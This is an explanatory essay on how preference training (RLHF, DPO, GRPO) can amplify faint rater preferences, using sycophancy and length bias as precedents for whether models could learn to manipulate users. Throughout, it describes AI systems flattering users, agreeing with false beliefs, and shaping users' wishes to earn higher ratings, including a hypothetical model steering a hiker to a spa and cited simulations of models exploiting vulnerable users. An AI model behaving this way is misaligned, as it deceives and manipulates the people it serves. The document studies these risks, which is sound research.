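# Sycophancy and length bias as evidence that training learns faint human preferences

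## What is preference training, and what is the dispute about?

Developers train a chat model such as ChatGPT or Claude in stages. During pretraining, the model learns to continue text, most of it from the web. Later stages turn it into an assistant that answers questions. In one of these, preference training, developers collect people's judgements of the model's answers and train the model to give more of the kind people rated higher. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used in 2022 to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

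Preference training can teach a model qualities that nobody knows how to write down as a rule, such as a helpful tone. It can also teach unwanted habits. Early chat models often agreed with users who were wrong, and many wrote far more than the question needed. People who worry about AI influence ask whether the same process could teach a model to change what its users believe or want, so that they rate it higher. Others doubt it, and much of the argument is about what we can conclude from those two habits.

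### From one comparison to a trained model

Suppose a user writes that she waters her cactus every day because the weather is hot, and asks how much water to give it. The model drafts two answers. Answer A says that daily watering rots the roots and that she should stop until the soil has dried out. Answer B calls her routine thoughtful and recommends a quarter of a cup. A rater, who may be a paid annotator, reads both and picks A. Developers can also collect ratings from ordinary users, usually as a thumbs up or thumbs down on a single answer.

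Developers cannot put every answer a model writes during training in front of a person, so they build a stand-in for the rater. This is the reward model. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual construction: developers take a language model that already follows instructions and add a small final layer, which outputs one number for each answer. Call that number r. The Bradley-Terry formula, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since the 1950s, connects the scores to the choices:

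P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The sigmoid converts any number into one between 0 and 1. If the two answers have equal scores, the formula gives A an even chance. A lead of one point gives A a 73% chance, and a lead of three points gives it 95%. Adding ten points to every score would not change these chances, because only the difference between the scores matters.

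Fitting the reward model means adjusting its scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible under the model. The fitting procedure minimizes the sum of −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all comparisons. If both cactus answers start with a score of zero, the rater's choice of A raises A's score and lowers B's. The adjustment is large when the rejected answer has the higher score, and it shrinks as the chosen answer's score rises further above the rejected one's.

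Raters disagree. If a hundred of them see the cactus answers and 56 prefer B, the flattering one, the opposing pushes balance when the formula gives B a 56% chance, which happens when B leads by about 0.24 points. So a slight majority produces a slight difference in score instead of averaging out to zero. In practice, hardly any pair of answers gets a hundred raters, so the reward model has to learn what many different pairs have in common, for instance that the chosen answer tended to be longer or to take the user's side.

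The final step trains the chat model itself. In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning the chat model is a policy, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt, and the model as it stood before this training is the base policy. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. In the notation of Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, the aim is to maximise

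average reward − (1/β) × KL(new policy, base policy)

KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another; it is zero when the two policies behave identically. The penalty exists because the reward model is a rough substitute for what people want, and a policy that chases the score without restraint finds its flaws. Lambert gives the example of a policy that repeats rare words because the reward model happens to score them well. The number β sets the optimisation pressure, that is, how far training moves the model from the base policy in pursuit of reward. (Many texts, Lambert's among them, put β in front of the penalty, which turns its meaning around.)

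Best-of-N selection uses a reward model without retraining anything. The base policy writes N answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. A larger N means more optimisation pressure, because the selected answer comes from further into the high-scoring tail of the policy's possible answers.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the policy directly on the pairs of chosen and rejected answers. In 2026, developers also train in many rounds, mix in other kinds of training, and use language models for much of the judging that people once did. With all these changes, the model still picks up patterns in the judgements.

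Lambert points out that RLHF usually treats each answer as a complete episode. The policy answers a prompt from a dataset, receives a score, and the episode ends. The answer has no effect on the next prompt, and the cactus owner never reads it, replies, or changes her mind.

Under a conversation-level reward, by contrast, the model receives one score for the entire exchange, with no indication of which turn earned it. In *MIMESIS* (2026), for example, the agent trains against a second language model, which plays the user and stays fixed. The agent has several complete conversations on the same task, and the algorithm compares their task rewards to decide whether to make the agent's turns in each one more or less likely. The developers also add coaching notes on individual responses, which give more information than the score alone. In this kind of training, what the model says early on can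 affect the reward by changing what the user says later.

### Sycophancy, length bias and user-shaping

Sycophancy is seeking approval in unwanted ways, especially by agreeing with a user's mistaken view or praising work more than it deserves. This definition follows *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). For example, a model might tell a user that the capital of Australia is Canberra. When the user replies that he is fairly sure it is Sydney, the model apologises and thanks him for the correction.

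Researchers define sycophancy in different ways. Shapira and colleagues restrict it to endorsing a false belief that the user has stated or implied, which makes it easier to measure but excludes flattery such as calling a mediocre poem a masterpiece. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, found no settled definition in the research they reviewed, and no study that measured whether people perceive the behaviour as sycophantic. They also found it hard to separate from personalisation, which is meant to adapt answers to the user. Politeness and uncertainty do not count as sycophancy, because a model can show either without endorsing a false premise, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in evaluating language models, notes. A practical check is to change only the user's stated opinion. If the model tells a neutral user that Australia's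 capital is Canberra but tells a user who favours Sydney that it is Sydney, the user's opinion changed the answer. If it says Sydney to everyone, the error comes from ignorance rather than sycophancy.

Length bias is a preference for longer answers beyond what their content justifies. For example, a user asks how many minutes to boil an egg for a soft yolk, and the model returns five paragraphs on egg sizes, altitude and the history of the egg timer when "about six" would do. A longer answer may be more informative, as *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) acknowledges, and then people have good reason to prefer it. Raters, the reward model fitted to their choices, and the trained chat model can each have the bias, and finding it in one does not establish how strong it is in the others.

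A model engages in user-shaping when it raises its reward by changing the user's beliefs, wishes, mood or habits instead of serving the user as they are. Suppose a user asks for help planning a difficult mountain hike. The model plans hikes badly, and users tend to give its routes a thumbs down. It says that the forecast looks poor and that she sounds tired, and suggests that a weekend at a spa might suit her better. She comes to want this too, the model books the spa without trouble, and she clicks thumbs up. Her satisfaction is real, but it comes from the model replacing a wish it could not fulfil with one it could.

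The simplest way to tell sycophancy from user-shaping is to ask whether the user had to change before the reward could arrive. The hiker did, but the apology would have pleased the man who thought Sydney was the capital without any change in him. Some cases blur the distinction, since praise for a bad business plan pleases its author today and might also leave him more dependent on praise next month. Many changes in users are welcome, such as the change in beliefs a student wants when she asks a model to explain fractions.

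User-shaping is also broader than manipulation. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, sort the many definitions of manipulation along four lines: whether the system has an incentive to influence people, whether it does so with something like intent, whether the influence is covert, and whether it does harm. The spa weekend clearly involves an incentive, but whether it harmed anyone is debatable. Intent is even harder to judge, since there may have been no plan behind the suggestion.

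### The dispute

The dispute begins with sceptics, who argue that preference training gives a model too weak a signal to learn much about influencing people. A chat model may produce dozens of replies in a conversation and get back a single score. That score depends mostly on things unrelated to influence, such as whether the answers were right, how hard the task was, and the user's mood. A remark that nudges the user's wishes might change the score only slightly.

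The reply is based on sycophancy and length bias. Raters preferred flattery and padding only slightly and inconsistently, and many chose the blunt or brief answer. Models still came out of preference training noticeably sycophantic and long-winded. According to the reply, if training could find and build on those faint preferences, it should also be able to find and build on a small reward for influencing users.

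The counterargument is that user-shaping works differently. Agreement and length are properties of the text, so they are present when the rater chooses, and the reward model can detect them directly. An effect on a person's wishes has to occur in the user first, perhaps several turns later, and then affect a rating. On this view, the precedents show that training is sensitive to faint preferences about answers, but leave open whether it is sensitive to faint effects that depend on changing the user.

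Much of the disagreement comes from treating three questions as one: whether an incentive exists, whether training produces behaviour that responds to it, and how strong that behaviour is.

Carroll and colleagues say that a system has an incentive for a behaviour when that behaviour would increase the reward it receives in training. They borrow the causal influence diagram, which draws arrows from the system's decisions to whatever those decisions affect, and onward to the reward. If a path runs from the decision through the user's state of mind to the reward, the system has an incentive to control that state of mind. The spa weekend has such a path, because the suggestion changes what the user wants and the changed wish leads to a thumbs up. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues more generally that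 any system trained to maximise a reward has an incentive to influence the source of that reward. The size of the incentive depends on the setup. Carroll and colleagues note that a system with little power over people gains little by trying to change them, and that training over longer stretches of interaction gives a system more opportunities to change them.

None of this implies that the model will learn the behaviour. Carroll and colleagues are explicit about this, and list reasons why an incentive may go unpursued: too little data, too little training, a model without the capacity, or a search that settles on some other decent strategy and stops improving. Some made-up numbers show the gap. Say that steering hikers toward spas would raise the share of thumbs up from 60% to 62%. The incentive is then real. But if the base policy tries this once in a million conversations, and the training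 run contains twenty thousand, the algorithm will almost certainly never see it happen and has nothing to reinforce. Williams and colleagues made a similar point about their own simulations. Even with users who all gave exploitable feedback, they did not take it for granted that the model would learn to exploit them, because it started out well-behaved and could discover new tactics only by random sampling. (It did learn, and quickly, which surprised them.)

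A model can also behave manipulatively without any incentive to do so, because it learned to imitate human writing, which contains manipulation. So manipulative behavior in a chat model does not show that its reward caused the behavior.

Saying that training rewards a behaviour also leaves open how strong the effect is. A model that has learned to steer hikers might do it in 3% of conversations or in 90%. Even for sycophancy, where researchers have studied the incentive far more, the size and direction of the effect vary. Shapira and colleagues show mathematically that preference training can push a model toward agreement or away from it, depending on which answers the reward model scores higher. Sharma and colleagues saw some forms of sycophancy rise and others fall as they optimised harder against a single reward model.

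## Why might training on whole conversations fail to teach a model to influence users?

The clearest published version of this doubt is about recommender systems, the algorithms that choose which videos or posts a person sees next. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argued in *Human Compatible* that an algorithm trained to maximise clicks will change its users so that their clicks become easier to predict, for instance by making their politics more extreme. In the Effective Altruism Forum post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, zdgroff (2021) accepted that a sophisticated enough system would do this, but doubted that existing ones did. Making people more predictable is hard, zdgroff reasoned, so any gain from it should be much smaller than both the noise and the gain from showing people what they already like to click on.

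In the comments, zdgroff added that changing what someone wants probably takes prolonged exposure. The algorithm would have to recommend many videos, and each click earns its own reward. Those direct rewards should be far larger than any later reward from having changed the person. nora replied that this depends on whether people are malleable in this way and whether the algorithms are strong enough to detect it, and guessed that both are true.

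There is no standard argument for why training on whole conversations might not teach a chat model to influence users. The argument has to be reconstructed from known facts about reinforcement learning, starting with how a reward changes a model.

### One score for every word

Developers who train chat models by reinforcement learning mostly use some version of the policy gradient. If a conversation earns a better reward than usual, training makes everything the model wrote in it more likely; if it earns a worse one, less likely. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, give the basic formula, which with a baseline added looks like this:

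change to the model ∝ (R − b) × Σ ∇ log π(token | everything before it)

R is the final reward and b is the baseline, such as the average reward of comparable conversations. The sum runs over every token (a word or piece of a word) the model wrote. Each term is the adjustment to the model's parameters that would make that token more likely. The factor (R − b) is the same for every token.

A thumbs up or down carries at most one bit of information, which training spreads across thousands of tokens. Suppose the model wrote twelve replies to the hiker it steered toward a spa. In the third, it remarked that she sounded tired. The others included a packing list, a wrong bus time and a decent joke. She clicks thumbs up, partly because a friend has just agreed to come along. Training makes all twelve replies more likely, including the one with the wrong bus time. The next week, another user gets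 the same remark about tiredness, loses his connection, and clicks thumbs down, so training makes the remark less likely.

Over enough conversations the accidents average out, because good moods and lost connections are no more common after the remark than without it. The policy gradient is unbiased, meaning that its average update points in the right direction. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (2023) includes a simplified case in which each step is independent of the others. In that case, a longer horizon (more steps over which rewards count) only adds random variation to the estimates. Training could therefore detect a small reward for influence in principle, so the skeptic has to argue that detecting it takes more data than developers have.

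Longer conversations make the update noisier. Each token adds a term to the sum, and luck in the final score multiplies every term. Wei and colleagues prove that if the reward stays between 0 and 1 and the terms stay below a fixed size on average, the variance of the update grows at most in proportion to the number of actions. When rewards accumulate step by step, the standard bounds grow with the cube of that number. An older bound in *Ranking Policy Gradient* (2019) grows with the square.

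These are ceilings, and real training can be much less noisy, but Wei and colleagues also measured the effect in simulated control tasks and found more noise relative to signal in longer episodes. In a pendulum-balancing task, they compared giving every action in an episode the same score with using a critic, a second network that estimates partway through an episode how well it is going. With five actions per episode, the shared score did better even at the smallest batch they tried, four episodes per update. With 25 actions, it needed batches of 256 episodes to overtake the version that relied most on its critic, and with 200 actions it needed about 65,000. These figures don't measure how much data either method needs to learn at all, only where one overtakes the other, but they suggest that a shared score needs much more data as episodes get longer.

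Unrelated rewards that arrive between an action and its payoff can also make the action's effect harder to detect. *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value* (2018) analyses a task with three phases, where an action in the first phase pays off in the third and the second brings unrelated rewards. The more those middle rewards vary, the lower the signal-to-noise ratio for the early action. A chat equivalent would be a nudge in the first reply, then an hour of help with a spreadsheet, then a rating.

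Extreme noise can stop learning altogether. Roberts and Tedrake (2008), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio Analysis of Policy Gradient Algorithms*, studied a simple algorithm that shifts all of a system's parameters at random, checks whether the result improved, and moves the parameters accordingly. They compared the part of each update that points along the true gradient with the part that points elsewhere. Adding noise unrelated to the parameters, as a user's bad mood is unrelated to the model, lowered this ratio, and very strong noise made the algorithm wander at random. The ratio also fell as the number of parameters grew, but applying that relation to a chat model would greatly understate its ratio, because chat model training calculates how each parameter affected the choice of words instead of changing them all at random and checking the result. Roberts and Tedrake did not vary the number of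 steps in an episode.

Live users add a difficulty that a laboratory can avoid, because their conversations can't be rerun. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the shared-score method that Wei and colleagues tested, compares several attempts from the same starting point, as *MIMESIS* does with its simulated user. A hard task lowers the scores of all the attempts equally, so it doesn't affect the comparison. But nobody can send the hiker back to the start of her conversation, in the same mood, to see how she would have rated it without the remark.

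### How many conversations would it take?

A short calculation puts numbers on the argument. Suppose a developer has n rated conversations, and the model shows some behaviour in a fraction q of them. Let d be the behaviour's reward gap, so the average reward with it minus the average reward without it. Let s be the standard deviation of the reward, roughly how far a single rating tends to fall from the average. Because each group's average is a little off by chance, the measured gap is off too, and its variance is

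s² / (qn) + s² / ((1 − q)n) = s² / (q(1 − q)n)

The square root of this is the standard error, the typical size of the miss. To tell the behaviour's effect from luck, the developer wants d to be some number z of standard errors. Setting d = z × s / √(q(1 − q)n) and solving for n gives

n = z² s² / (q(1 − q) d²)

With thumbs up counted as 1 and thumbs down as 0, s is 0.5 when half the ratings are positive. With z = 3, the measured gap has the wrong sign only about once in 740 tries. Here are three invented behaviours:

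| Behaviour | Effect on share of thumbs up (d) | How often it occurs (q) | Conversations needed (n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common, with a modest effect | 0.06 | 0.5 | 2,500 |
| Common, with a faint effect | 0.01 | 0.5 | 90,000 |
| Rare, with a faint effect | 0.01 | 0.01 | about 2.3 million |

The number of conversations needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size d, so an effect one-sixth as large requires 36 times as many conversations. If the behaviour is also rare, the number grows by a further factor of about 25. A skeptic would say that agreement and length resemble the first row, while user-shaping resembles the third.

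The formula assumes that conversations are independent, that ratings have the same spread with and without the behaviour, and that the behaviour occurs at random. If the model mostly flatters people who are already pleased, flattery will seem to raise ratings more than it does. The value of s also depends on how generously users rate. If 90% of ratings are positive, s drops to 0.3 and every figure in the last column falls by nearly two thirds.

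The choice of z matters more. Training makes a small change after every batch, even when the evidence is inconclusive, and a weak tendency in the right direction can add up. At z = 1 the faint, common behaviour needs 10,000 conversations instead of 90,000, and the measured gap still has the right sign 84% of the time. As the behaviour becomes more common, q rises and further learning gets easier. The numbers in the table are therefore better for comparing behaviours than for predicting when a model will learn one.

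The calculation also treats each behaviour separately and gives the whole conversation one score. Training can pool evidence from many related situations, and some methods assign credit to smaller parts of the text, such as the one in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), which estimates how much each part of an answer contributed to its score. Either would reduce the data needed.

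### Delay, rarity and differences between users

Delay mainly reduces d. Suppose a remark would raise the rating of its own reply by 0.06, but the user gives a ten-reply conversation roughly the average rating of its replies. The remark then raises the final rating by 0.006. At q = 0.5, the number of conversations needed rises from 2,500 to 250,000.

If the payoff from influencing a user comes after the conversation has ended, training doesn't reward the influence at all. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) notes that, in general, if influencing someone takes N steps, a system trained on episodes shorter than N can never do it during training. Even a long enough episode may leave too little time to benefit from the influence, since the system could have spent those steps pleasing the user instead. In one of the paper's toy examples, a system can turn a man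 into a conspiracy theorist in a single step, but doing so is worthwhile only if the episode lasts at least three steps. In a shorter episode, d is negative. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) describes shortening the horizon as a possible safeguard because, in theory, slow changes in users would then be too small for the system to pick up.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* that DPO applied step by step learns which text is preferable at each step, but cannot credit an early decision with a later success. They are writing about systems that search the web, but preference training on single replies has the same limitation, so it cannot credit a remark with changing a user's mind five replies later.

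None of this protects users from influence that is rewarded immediately. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* gives the example of clickbait, which raises engagement now but later reduces the user's trust in the system. A system trained with a short horizon learns to serve clickbait, while one trained with a longer horizon may learn to stop. The skeptic's argument applies best to slow influence, and much less to a reply that frightens someone into clicking thumbs up.

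Rarity affects q because a model that starts out well-behaved seldom tries to change what a user wants, and if the tactic takes several moves, the model has to carry out every one. If it takes three moves, and the model makes each with a chance of one in ten given the ones before, the full sequence occurs in one conversation in a thousand. *h1* (2025), a paper on training language models to reason through long chains of steps, similarly derives that when success over the whole chain is rare, the signal-to-noise ratio for improving any one step is proportional to the number of attempts times the chance that the whole chain succeeds.

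But rarity is a weaker obstacle than faintness, because the number of conversations needed is roughly inversely proportional to q but inversely proportional to the square of d. If the completed three-move tactic raised the share of thumbs up by 0.1, about 225,000 conversations would be enough. That is a tenth of what the rare one-point behaviour needs, even though the tactic is ten times rarer. The skeptic's best argument is therefore that influence is faint. Rarity helps the skeptic's case only a little, unless the behaviour is so rare that it never occurs during training.

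When users respond differently to a tactic, averaging can hide its effect on some of them. If a tactic does nothing to 98% of users and raises the chance of a thumbs up by 0.5 among the other 2%, the average effect d is 0.01, and at q = 0.5 training needs 90,000 conversations to learn it. If the tactic even slightly irritates the majority, the average effect can vanish or turn negative.

Influence is easier to learn if the model can recognise the susceptible 2% of users from what they write. Within that group d is 0.5, and 36 conversations are enough. Finding 36 such people takes about 1,800 conversations. I think this is the weakest point in the skeptic's case, and it is close to nora's question about whether recommender systems can detect who is malleable. Williams and colleagues ran simulations in which 2% of users were vulnerable.

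Sparse ratings reduce n without changing d, s or q. If one conversation in a hundred ends with a click (an invented rate), collecting 90,000 rated conversations requires nine million conversations. Developers can ask for feedback more often, but Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) note in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* that asking can disrupt the conversation. They tried to use the feedback people give without being asked, such as a follow-up message saying what was wrong with the answer. Training on the content of those messages helped with short, human-written test questions but not with longer, more complex ones. Careless clicking, by contrast, lowers d. If a quarter of raters click at random, the average effect shrinks by a quarter and the required n rises by 78%.

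A developer could avoid sparse ratings by fitting a reward model to the conversations that people did rate, then using it to score as many others as the developer can afford to compute. But the reward model can learn that influencing users earns higher ratings only from the rated conversations. If the difference in ratings is too faint to show up there, the chat model may never learn it.

Training runs are also finite, so small effects can be lost in noise. A run of 20,000 rated conversations can separate an effect of about 0.02 from noise at z = 3 if half the conversations contain the behaviour. If only one in a hundred does, the effect has to be about 0.11. A model may also learn less late in a run than early on. In *Non-Uniform Noise-to-Signal Ratio in the REINFORCE Policy-Gradient Estimator*, Han and Yang (2026) found that the noise typically grew relative to the signal as the policy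 approached an optimum. Their examples are mathematical control systems, so it is a guess that chat models behave the same way. If they do, a model that is already helpful will be slow to learn the last small gains, and the skeptic would say that influencing users is one of them.

A company has other ways to select for influence, though. Carroll and colleagues warn that repeated retraining and tuning on short-term measures could favour long-term manipulation even without reinforcement learning. A company could give half its users one version of a model and half another, then keep whichever gets more thumbs up. Because it is comparing whole models, it does not need to know which remark made the difference, and q is 0.5 by design. A one-point difference takes 90,000 rated conversations to establish, which a popular service could collect quickly. The versions would already have to differ in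 how they influence people, but nobody would have to intend it.

### What the skeptic should expect to see

If the argument is right, models trained on ordinary ratings should become sycophantic well before they become good at changing users. Influence that works within one reply should also appear before influence that takes several replies. If conversations get longer but still receive only one score at the end, slow influence should become harder to learn, unless the developer adds more conversations to compensate.

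Experimenters can also raise q directly by training a model on examples of the behaviour before training it with the reward. If influence then grows, but never appears without the examples, the behaviour was originally too rare for the reward to reinforce. If it fades despite the examples, the reward for it was too small or absent.

A model that learned to shape users strongly from a few thousand ordinary conversations, where each nudge was worth a point or less, would be strong evidence against the skeptic. Learning to manipulate simulated users who reward it lavishly would be much weaker evidence, since by the same formula large effects need little data.

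Even then, a model might change its users as a side effect of pleasing them. Another commenter on zdgroff's post, reallyeli, suggested separating the two in recommender systems by offering the algorithm one item that people are likely to click on and another that they are less likely to click on but that makes those who do more polarised. For a chat model, the second option would be a reply that users like less now but that changes them so that they give higher ratings later. The skeptic expects a model trained on whole conversations to choose the reply that users like more now.

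## How did a slight preference for longer answers become much longer answers?

Length bias is easier to trace than sycophancy because a program can count tokens at every stage, from the raters' choices to the finished model's answers. Singhal and colleagues did this in 2023 for three sets of comparisons. Their models, all trained from Llama-7B, are old and small by today's standards, but the study covers every stage.

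### From the labels to the trained model

The preference labels in the three datasets came from different sources. WebGPT contains 19,600 comparisons in which human annotators chose between long answers to open-ended questions. Stack pairs answers from Stack Exchange, a group of mostly technical question-and-answer sites, and treats the one with more upvotes as preferred. RLCD used no human raters. A language model wrote both replies, one of them after being told, for example, to be unhelpful, and the dataset labels that one as rejected. Only WebGPT is a clear case of raters with a faint preference, though Stack comes fairly close.

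| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward-model score and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Mean length before and after training (tokens) | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain unrelated to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

The correlations compare the lengths of eight answers to the same prompt with the reward model's scores for them. A correlation of 1 would mean that scores rose in exact step with length, and 0 that they had no linear relation to it. Much of the strengthening had already happened in the reward model. WebGPT's annotators chose the shorter answer in about 44% of comparisons, but length accounts for roughly half the variation in the reward model's scores (a correlation of 0.72).

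The researchers then trained the chat models with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual algorithm for RLHF at the time, and WebGPT answers more than doubled in length. Before this training, the model answered a question about why adults don't roll out of bed with one sentence about muscle memory. Afterwards it wrote seven sentences, including some discussion of medication for people who move a lot at night. The increase on Stack looks smaller partly because the setup cut answers off at about 256 tokens, and many were already near that limit.

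Singhal and colleagues measured how much of the higher reward came from length by sorting answers into bins 20 tokens wide and comparing the average score within each bin before and after training. If the model had learned to write better answers of the same length, scores within the bins would have risen. On WebGPT, improvement within bins made up only 2% of the total gain, and the rest came from answers moving into longer bins. The 2% figure is uncertain because few answers after training were as short as the old ones, which left little to compare. A second run with a stronger penalty for moving away from the base policy kept the lengths closer together, and improvement within bins made up 15% of its gain.

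"A Long Way to Go" also describes training without a reward model, scoring each answer only by how close it came to a target length somewhat above the model's usual one. Twelve simulated annotators, built on OpenAI models, compared the trained models' answers with the starting model's. On WebGPT, they preferred the length-trained model's answers 56% of the time, against 58% for the model trained with a reward model. On Stack and RLCD, the length-trained model scored one point higher than the one trained with a reward model.

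The reward model seems to have learned length over the other things annotators cared about because length was one of the few patterns simple enough to learn from their noisy choices. The best clue comes from its training, during which the researchers tracked how far the preferred answer's score was above the rejected one's. For most comparisons the gap stayed near zero, so the model had not learned to tell which answer people would pick. Its confident predictions, right or wrong, mostly favoured the longer answer. On WebGPT pairs it had not trained on, it picked the preferred answer only 61.5% of the time, not much better than always picking the longer one.

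### Attempts to stop the growth

Singhal and colleagues first tried changing the reinforcement learning step by strengthening the penalty for leaving the base policy, rescaling the rewards, dropping answers over a certain length, and subtracting points for length. When these changes worked, they shortened WebGPT answers from 230 tokens to between 120 and 128, but never below the starting model's 100. Some versions stopped the reward from rising, perhaps because there was little besides length to improve. With rescaled rewards, the simulated annotators rated the 128-token answers about as highly as the 230-token ones.

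Changing the comparisons had more effect, at least on some datasets. The researchers balanced the data by throwing out pairs until the preferred answer was, say, 20 tokens longer as often as it was 20 tokens shorter. This removed the correlation with length on WebGPT (−0.13) and Stack (−0.09), but left it at 0.62 on RLCD.

On Stack, training with the balanced reward model shortened the model's answers from 203 tokens to 148, and the annotators preferred them to the ordinary run's answers 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the balanced reward model predicted people's choices 52.6% of the time, barely better than chance, and the paper gives no results for a chat model trained with it. The Stack comparisons evidently contained other patterns that a reward model could learn once length was balanced, while the WebGPT comparisons may have contained very few, or few that a model of this size could find.

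Another method added pairs in which an answer to the question beat an answer to some unrelated question. This trains the reward model to use the content of the answer, though it doesn't target length directly. On WebGPT it halved the reward model's correlation with length, to 0.35, and the trained model's answers fell to 139 tokens, while annotators judged them almost as good. On RLCD it also lowered the correlation, but the answers were longer than in the ordinary run (112 tokens against 94). A weaker correlation in the reward model therefore doesn't guarantee shorter answers.

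### Did the raters' preference cause it?

Raters were sometimes right to prefer longer answers, because the longer answers were better. When asked in a quiz what a strong magnet can separate, the WebGPT model answered "paper cups and plastic cups" before training. Afterwards it correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails, and explained at some length why the other options were wrong. Sorting answers into bins by length doesn't distinguish this kind of growth from padding, because any improvement that takes extra words moves an answer into a longer bin. So the 2% figure for WebGPT doesn't mean that 98% of the improvement was fake.

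However, better quality cannot fully explain the longer answers. When the reward model was confidently wrong, it had usually scored a longer answer above a shorter one that people preferred. On Stack, the balanced data also produced answers that were both shorter and preferred.

The simulated annotators may be biased too, since language models used as judges are known to favour long answers. This doesn't affect the measured lengths, but it weakens any claim that the trained models improved. The best evidence against a pure length bias in the judges is a comparison Singhal and colleagues made with a cruder method, which took eight answers from the base policy and kept the longest. On WebGPT these answers averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of the time against the starting model, while the length-only training run won 56% with answers of 118 tokens. The researchers guess that the penalty for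 leaving the base policy kept the model from padding with repetition and pushed it toward more descriptive answers. The Stack result also went against any length bias in the judges.

I think the most serious objection is that the training algorithm may lengthen answers by itself. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found a flaw of this kind in GRPO, a method that compares several attempts at the same prompt. GRPO divides each answer's share of the update by the number of tokens in it. If a wrong answer earns a penalty of 1, each token gets a penalty of 0.01 in a 100-token answer but only 0.001 in a 1,000-token answer. GRPO therefore discourages long wrong answers less per token than short ones, and the model drifts toward long wrong answers. Among correct answers, the same division favours shorter ones.

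Answers can grow longer even without a rater. Liu and colleagues used GRPO to train a model on maths problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and the answers kept growing after the reward had almost stopped rising. When they removed GRPO's division by answer length, along with a second adjustment for how much scores varied on each question, length still rose with reward at first but did not keep climbing, and wrong answers became much shorter. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) traces the growth to the same cause, and found that training on both correct and incorrect answers produced longer output than training on correct ones alone. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the effect is minor in a single GRPO step, where correct and incorrect answers roughly balance, and larger in a related algorithm called GSPO.

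Liu and colleagues found the same division in several public implementations of PPO, including TRL, the software library that Singhal and colleagues used, so the flaw may have added to the growth in 2023. It can't have been enough on its own, because Singhal and colleagues also ran PPO with a reward model trained to prefer harmless answers. That model's scores fell slightly with length (a correlation of −0.3), and the answers didn't get longer. The balanced Stack run, where answers shrank, is further evidence that the flaw wasn't enough. The evidence is weaker for WebGPT, the dataset with human annotators. The best test there is the run with added unrelated answers, which changed only the reward model's training data and removed most of the growth.

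DPO also lengthened answers in the three settings above, from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT, for example, even though it has no separate reward model or reinforcement learning loop. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) studied two more sets of human comparisons. In Anthropic's collection of assistant conversations, the preferred replies averaged 79.6 tokens and the rejected ones 75.7, a gap of about a twentieth of the standard deviation. In a set of summaries of Reddit posts, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. Models trained on these comparisons with DPO wrote answers about twice as long on average. On the Anthropic data, this took less than a tenth of one pass through the comparisons.

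A DPO-trained model implicitly scores any answer by how much more probable training has made it. Park and colleagues found that this score had little or no relation to length on the original comparisons, but length explained 30–46% of its variation on answers that the trained models wrote themselves. The bias was therefore stronger on answers unlike those the raters had compared, and a check on the raters' data would have missed it.

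DPO's implied score is a sum over tokens, so longer answers have more room to score very high or very low. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that this makes DPO itself sensitive to length, and reports that a corrected version shortened answers by 10–40% while improving their quality. The doubling that Park and colleagues found probably comes from both the raters' small preference and DPO's sensitivity to length.

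These objections weaken the precedent but don't refute it. Faint preferences helped produce much longer answers, and changing the comparisons could reduce or reverse the growth. But the 55.7% preference alone doesn't explain the increase from 100 to 230 tokens, since the reward model exaggerated that preference and the software may also have added some length.

### Length bias in newer models

The simplest remedy for length bias is to subtract a fixed amount of reward for each token. ODIN, a method from 2024, gives the reward model separate outputs for length and quality and keeps only the quality output. Both approaches assume that reward rises with length in a straight line. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) found that, in the reward models it tested, the score rose steeply with length among short answers, then flattened and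 sometimes dipped among long ones. A fixed penalty per token that is right for short answers would therefore penalize long ones too much. The paper's method trains a small second model to learn this curve, then trains the reward model to stop following it.

Some newer reward models are biased against long answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five publicly available reward models on school maths problems. Each problem had a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (about 170 words), and a padded version of the correct answer (about 477 words). A reward model without length bias should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether or not the correct answer is padded. The oldest of the five, built on a language model called DeBERTa, did no better than chance when the answers were of similar length, but usually picked the correct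 one when it was padded. Several newer models showed the opposite bias, and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a padded correct one. Their developers had trained them on data selected to remove the preference for long answers, and apparently overcorrected.

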